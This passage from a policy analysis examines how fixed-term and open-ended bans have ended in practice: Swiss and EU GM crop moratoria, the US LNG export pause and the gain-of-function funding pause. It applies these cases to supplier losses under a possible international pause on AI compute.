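Longer terms can still reduce supplier losses somewhat, even when suppliers expect renewals. A 12-month ban renewed half the time costs the supplier 192, the same as the halt with yearly reviews, because the supplier knows the ban won't change before the term ends. That advantage disappears if officials can also lift the ban early, as they did in the Gulf.

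A fixed term can be extended well past its original length, as happened in Switzerland. In November 2005, voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. By 2021, parliament had extended it four times, to the end of 2025, so the ban would last at least 20 years.

The European Union's halt on new genetically modified crops began with no set end date. According to ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, the last approval came in October 1998. In June 1999, five member states said they would seek to suspend new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing the products. The EU still had a procedure for approving crops one at a time, but it stopped approving them. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental agreements, a World Trade Organization panel later found that this amounted to a general moratorium in practice.

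Exporters also received an assurance that proved far too optimistic. *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology, reports that in July 2000 EU ministers supported continuing the moratorium until the European Commission had prepared proposals for the rules. The Commission assured the United States that it would produce these by the end of the year and that the moratorium would be lifted. It adopted the proposals in July 2001, but the moratorium continued until May 2004, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*. An exporter that expected the moratorium to end when the proposals were adopted would have been wrong by almost three years.

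American industry groups said the EU's moratorium on genetically modified products had cost exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*. The groups had an interest in a high figure, and many European consumers did not want the products anyway. Daniel Mittler of Greenpeace predicted that American companies would "not sell a bushel more" of their modified grain because of the WTO ruling. Mittler had an interest too, but a halt of more than five years gives customers plenty of time to lose the habit of buying.

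The American pause on gas export permits ended differently. In January 2024, the Biden administration stopped approving new exports of liquefied natural gas to countries without a US free trade agreement while it studied their effects. *Judge overturns Biden's LNG export pause* (Farah, 2024) reported that a federal judge suspended the pause "in its entirety, effective immediately" on 1 July. But Infomarine's *US LNG export projects on hold* found that the pause still seemed to be in effect after the ruling, because the Department of Energy wanted to finish its environmental reviews first.

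President Trump ordered the pause lifted on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and U.S. LNG Exports*. The Commonwealth project in Louisiana received approval in mid-February, about seven and a half months after the court ruling. Oil & Gas Journal's *DOE OKs Commonwealth LNG exports, the first authorization since Biden admin pause* calls this the first approval since the pause, although the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders restart of new LNG export permit approvals* says the Biden administration had also approved one. Commonwealth still needed further approvals before it could decide to build, and it did not expect to produce gas until 2029.

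From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause when it issued a new framework for reviewing such research, according to the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Although this was an orderly end to a conditional halt, officials had still not decided what to do about a handful of the studies they had stopped in 2014, *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reported the day the pause ended. A company supplying the laboratories running those studies could not have counted on orders just because the pause was over.

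Only the Swiss ban had a fixed term, so these cases are better evidence about conditions and official assurances than about how often governments keep to end dates. The researcher also chose them because their endings were irregular, and bans that expired on time attract less attention.

An international halt could also end sooner than announced. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats can catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth its cost. With the paper's example numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unsupportable from the start.

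If a treaty announced a five-year pause, chip suppliers might therefore doubt that it would last that long. A supplier that believed the date and mothballed its line would miss six months of sales, worth 180 in the idle-line model, if the agreement collapsed without warning.

Governments could make an end date more believable by passing a law under which the ban lapses unless the legislature renews it. They could also promise to pay suppliers for any extension. In the model, an unexpected six-month extension cost the supplier 78, so a payment of 13 a month would cover it. The payments would give the finance ministry a reason to want the ban to end on time, which would help suppliers but be dangerous if the safety work is late.

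Ord objects to automatic resumption and argues that development should restart only after society has decided there is a compelling case for reversing the ban. Lifland and colleagues take a middle position, treating a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume. A law could set a date for such rules to replace the ban, but if the rules required a permit for each training run, suppliers would still need to know when the regulator would decide the first applications.
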